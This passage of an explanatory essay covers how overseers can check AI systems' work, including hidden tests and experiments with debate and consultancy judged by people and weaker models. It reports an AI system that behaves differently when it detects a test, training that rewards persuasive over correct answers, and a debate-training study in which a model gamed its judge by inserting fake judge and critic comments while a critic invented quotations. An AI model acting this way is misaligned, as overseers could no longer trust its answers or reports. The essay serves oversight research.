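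This problem can also affect the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed the project about the two-dimensional shape and wrongly reported that the Lean theorem matched the claim. Qiu and colleagues measured how well six models make such comparisons, using 197 cases from real projects. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with the 56% that a model would get by calling every case a mismatch. But Astra had proposed the reference answers, and a person reviewed only the cases in which it was uncertain. A model that made the same confident mistakes as Astra would have received credit for them. GPT-6.1 Sol may be better than the other five, but its higher score could also come from sharing more of Astra's mistakes.

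A second check adds more if it fails in different ways from the first. Lean's kernel and laboratory measurements are both examples. The kernel doesn't learn from text, so it can't pick up a common mistake that way. Repeating an AI system's experiment with the same system mainly guards against chance errors, as when a laboratory repeats its own work with the same faulty instrument.

### From questions people can check to questions they can't

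Suppose people have confirmed all of a system's answers to 300 questions. If they drew those questions at random from all the questions it answers, its error rate is probably below 1%. But the sample can only include questions whose answers people can check. They may need the most help with the others, and the system may do worse on those.

The way developers train AI systems can make the difference larger. Developers commonly ask people to rate a system's answers, then adjust the system to get higher ratings. Raters catch most mistakes in arithmetic, so the training favours correct answers. They miss many mistakes about whether a safety method will still work on much more capable systems, so there the training favours answers that look convincing. The system could therefore become accurate on questions where raters catch most mistakes and merely persuasive on questions where they miss many,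 without any plan to deceive. This tendency to persuade is the closest equivalent of an expert's vested interest, and every copy of the system shares it.

A good record is weakest as evidence of reliability when the system can tell which answers people will check and behaves differently on the rest. An unreliable system like this would pass the checks as often as a reliable one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart.

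Overseers can respond by hiding tests among ordinary work, as the Houston Forensic Science Center does with its examiners. Suppose a system gives wrong answers 20% of the time when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of hidden tests, it has a 2% chance of failing each one and only a 13% chance of passing 100 of them. If it recognises 99%, its chance of passing all 100 is 82%. Hidden tests can therefore work well when a system recognises most of them, but not when it recognises almost all of them. The tests also have to resemble the questions that nobody can check, and somebody has to know the answers to the tests.

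### Metrics, experiments and thought

This problem is more serious for some kinds of work than for others. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research (research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people can measure success with a metric, such as training efficiency. In normal science, people run experiments and interpret the results. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

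Carlsmith's categories depend on how people test an idea, not how someone came up with it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because mathematicians could check the derivations and astronomers could check the predictions. He thinks people have a decent record of evaluating fields such as biology and physics, and that much alignment research is similar. He is more worried about the part that resembles philosophy or predictions about the distant future, which people have been worse at evaluating. That part has a lot in common with Nguyen's cognitive islands.

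One reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking more than this suggests. He had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Probably one group had measured how long the chemical took to clear from the gap between the cells and wrongly assumed that this was the reabsorption time. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both figures, so no replication rate would reveal the mistake. Carlsmith replied that if an AI system suggested this explanation, people could probably test it with another experiment.

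The reader answered that an overseer also needs to know what the system has failed to mention. An overseer can usually check whether a system is right that a paper is missing a particular idea, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this was no harder in alignment than in other sciences, provided the system was not deliberately holding ideas back. The two came to largely agree on that comparison, though it is not very reassuring if the problem is hard in every science. Overseers could give a system papers with known gaps and count how many it finds, but this would measure its ability to find the kinds of gaps people had already noticed.

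Another reader thought the three categories were a distraction and that only the difference between easy and hard verification mattered. In his view, scientists eventually abandon bad ideas because the evidence becomes too strong to ignore, while bad ideas persist in philosophy and their supporters hire like-minded people. Carlsmith accepted this framing, but he thought that experiments and formal methods were among the main things that make verification easy. He also agreed with a third reader that research to make AI systems more capable might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can measure capability by revenue, among other things, and can try again after a failure, but they must rely on fallible judgement to decide whether a very capable system is safe.

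### When the original authors grade the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that had no automatic score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

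The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results on one of the papers. An outsider who saw only that the code ran could easily have judged the work more favourably.

This design avoids several of the usual problems. The agents could not have learned the answers from published papers, and the authors had thought about the questions for far longer than an ordinary reviewer would. The researchers describe peer review as overstretched and partly random. But two papers are a very small sample, authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own, and newer systems might do better.

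The researchers could judge the agents because they had already worked on the same questions themselves. Overseers could use more unpublished papers as hidden tests, but the supply is limited, and the tests only measure how well a system does on questions that people can answer. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release presumably had no unpublished human solution to compare with the model's.

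## Experiments in which non-experts judge stronger AI systems

Few experts have an unpublished answer to hand, so researchers have also looked for ways to help judges who know less than the AI system. They have mostly tested two procedures, debate and consultancy. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who picks one. In consultancy, one system, the consultant, argues for a single answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. Experimenters normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and then reads its defence of the answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

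### Why debate might favour the truth

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent while an opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. Goldman's listener can't judge the arguments and has to guess from who argues better, whereas debate is supposed to narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it directly.

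Suppose an AI system claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. An opponent says the total is wrong. The first system must then state the total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total. If they do but the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is also wrong. The opponent says which, and the first system splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one number is left and the judge looks it up, having done ten additions instead of 1,023.

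*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the original theory of debate, in which a person who can solve only problems in the class P judges an AI system that can solve those in PSPACE. Roughly, a computer can solve problems in P in a reasonable number of steps. It can solve problems in PSPACE with a reasonable amount of memory, but doing so may take longer than the age of the universe. If the number of rounds of debate can grow with the size of the problem, a judge limited to P could in principle settle any question in PSPACE. This assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaws in the opponent's argument and that the judge makes no mistakes.

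### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater sometimes knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. The standard example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false, but neither debater can work out which. An honest debater who challenges one at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

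Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a false statement that the opponent can't easily find. Judges have no good rule for handling such arguments. If the judge requires the opponent to identify the false statement, a dishonest debater nearly always wins. If the opponent only has to say that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat true arguments the same way.

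In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that the opponent estimate how likely each part of a claim is to be right, without having to name the false one. One system, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probabilities. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't tell which range contains a factor either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong.

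The proof for this proposal requires arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument that depends on all 1,000 of its parts being right fails this condition. If each part independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 37% of the time. The prover would have to find a more stable argument, and one may not exist for every true claim. None of the experiments described below used this procedure.

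### A test on 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first experiments with people, which were discouraging. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when judges could see the text too, so debate may have helped mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked.

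Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, mirror molecules and images of black holes. Each participant first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft, and then chose between two more specific statements. By design, about half the participants started with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the specific statements, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the participant chose again. The researchers analysed the judgments of 507 people across several versions of the procedure.

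| Procedure | Who judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

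In the basic debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. If debate were equally likely to move people in either direction, a split that uneven would occur about once in 400 experiments. The gain remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

This is good evidence that the debates moved the judges towards the truth, but afterwards they still gave only 53 right answers out of 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The judges started below 50% because so many of them held false beliefs, so a procedure that merely confused everybody into guessing would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%. But confusion would have lowered the accuracy of those who began with a true general belief, and theirs rose from 62% to 70%. Among those who began with a false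 one, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below chance. Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, the largest increase in any of the single-judge procedures, without making them more accurate. But 60% of the consultancy group had started with true general beliefs, so it had less room to improve than the debate group. After the arguments, the debate group was nine percentage points more accurate, but a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time in groups of this size.

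Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general or only which statement to pick. They showed some participants a debate about one question and then asked them a different question on the same topic. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was almost the same as after the basic debate but not significantly better than chance.

To get the voting results, Carro and colleagues took the same judgments and afterwards put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, so the members never voted together or knew they were in a group. Voting would be expected to improve accuracy somewhat, because if three people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 65% of the time. Talking to one another made people more confident but no more accurate. Those who discussed the debate in groups were right 63.0%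 of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was still somewhat useful, since 74% of judgments made after a debate were right when the person's confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

Real overseers rarely choose between two answers, one of which must be right, and a debate between two wrong answers will still produce a winner. The questions also tested knowledge of single facts, whereas an overseer may have to judge a long chain of reasoning.

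No specialist verified the statements either. In one pair, the statement labelled true was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The statement labelled false was that the government had supported research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. In the debate that Carro and colleagues print, the AI system's defence of the first statement included the claims that a ban in 1973 had constrained a functioning market and that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The second statement was partly true, because the government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971. A judge who knew this, or who noticed that the ban came before Concorde entered service, could have had sensible reasons for choosing the statement labelled false.

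### Judges who already have strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because people have strong feelings about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

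Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and people with mainstream views both improved by about seven points with debate. Sceptics also improved by five points with a consultant, so debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant for them. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a consultant.

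The consultancy sessions show roughly how much the truth helps a persuader. Judges who had been wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while judges who had been right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. When a consultant persuaded a judge to switch, the odds that the new answer was right therefore rose by a factor of only about 1.5.

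Rahman and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence using the Brier score, where lower is better and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline. After consultancy they scored 0.335, so they would have done better to say "50%" every time.

### When the judge is a weaker AI system

Human judges are slow and expensive, so overseers may often use AI judges instead. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently improve AI judges' accuracy. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could have been chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, so debates gave them less new information.

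The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from true or false beliefs, to make them resemble the human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50% to 60%, but several other models hardly changed. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either, as one might expect of models that share mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

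Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a clearer pattern on programming problems and logic puzzles. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it, so neither has to defend something it thinks is false. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

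They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because a judge can get high accuracy by approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

where *a* is the number of solutions that deserve the verdict and get it, *b* the number that get it wrongly, and *c* the number that deserve it but get the other one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

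| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7 to +14 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1 point (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0 points | 67%, 53% |

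(The last column covers only cases in which the judge's verdict was right. The range for the first pair reflects two different sets of instructions to the judge.)

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism was enough.

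An overseer could test for both conditions before relying on debate, but comparing the critic with the judge requires questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a judge can trace a suspicious example through a program by reasoning alone but can't work out what Congress did in 1971 that way.

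### Training systems to win debates

All these experiments used debaters that had already been trained. Irving and his colleagues had wanted to use debate during training, when a system gets rewards for winning and might learn either to be right or to fool the judge. Fooling the judge is a kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task well.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions, and the researchers did not use the correct answers in training. In ordinary training, the model's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

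With ordinary training, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and later almost all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate training largely prevented this. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two:

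$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The gain of two percentage points is small. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which probably matters more because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with limits, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. A rebuttal from the solver helped that weaker judge, unlike the rebuttals in Elasky's experiments.

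In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned this only slowly, though it could learn to recognise correct solutions well enough, so being right evidently did not make it easy to convince the judge.

### Persuasion without the truth

Human judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to who is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a common weakness in human judgment. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewritten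 debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are on questions that have no agreed answer. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. These debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

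The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they produced. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

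The consultancy sessions on COVID-19 suggest that persuading is somewhat easier when the claim is true, and these experiments don't show that AI systems can argue equally well for falsehoods. But a judge who can't check the facts has little protection against a persuader who can produce so many of them. Nobody answers the persuader in consultancy, whereas in debate an equally skilled opponent does, which may partly cancel the advantage. Kenton and Carro both used short speeches, which reduce the advantage of volume but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake.

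A debate can mislead a judge even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that accurate statements can influence how a judge interprets the evidence. For example, a judge might correctly decide that a new drug lowers blood pressure but also conclude that doctors should prescribe it, because neither side had reason to mention that an older drug works better.
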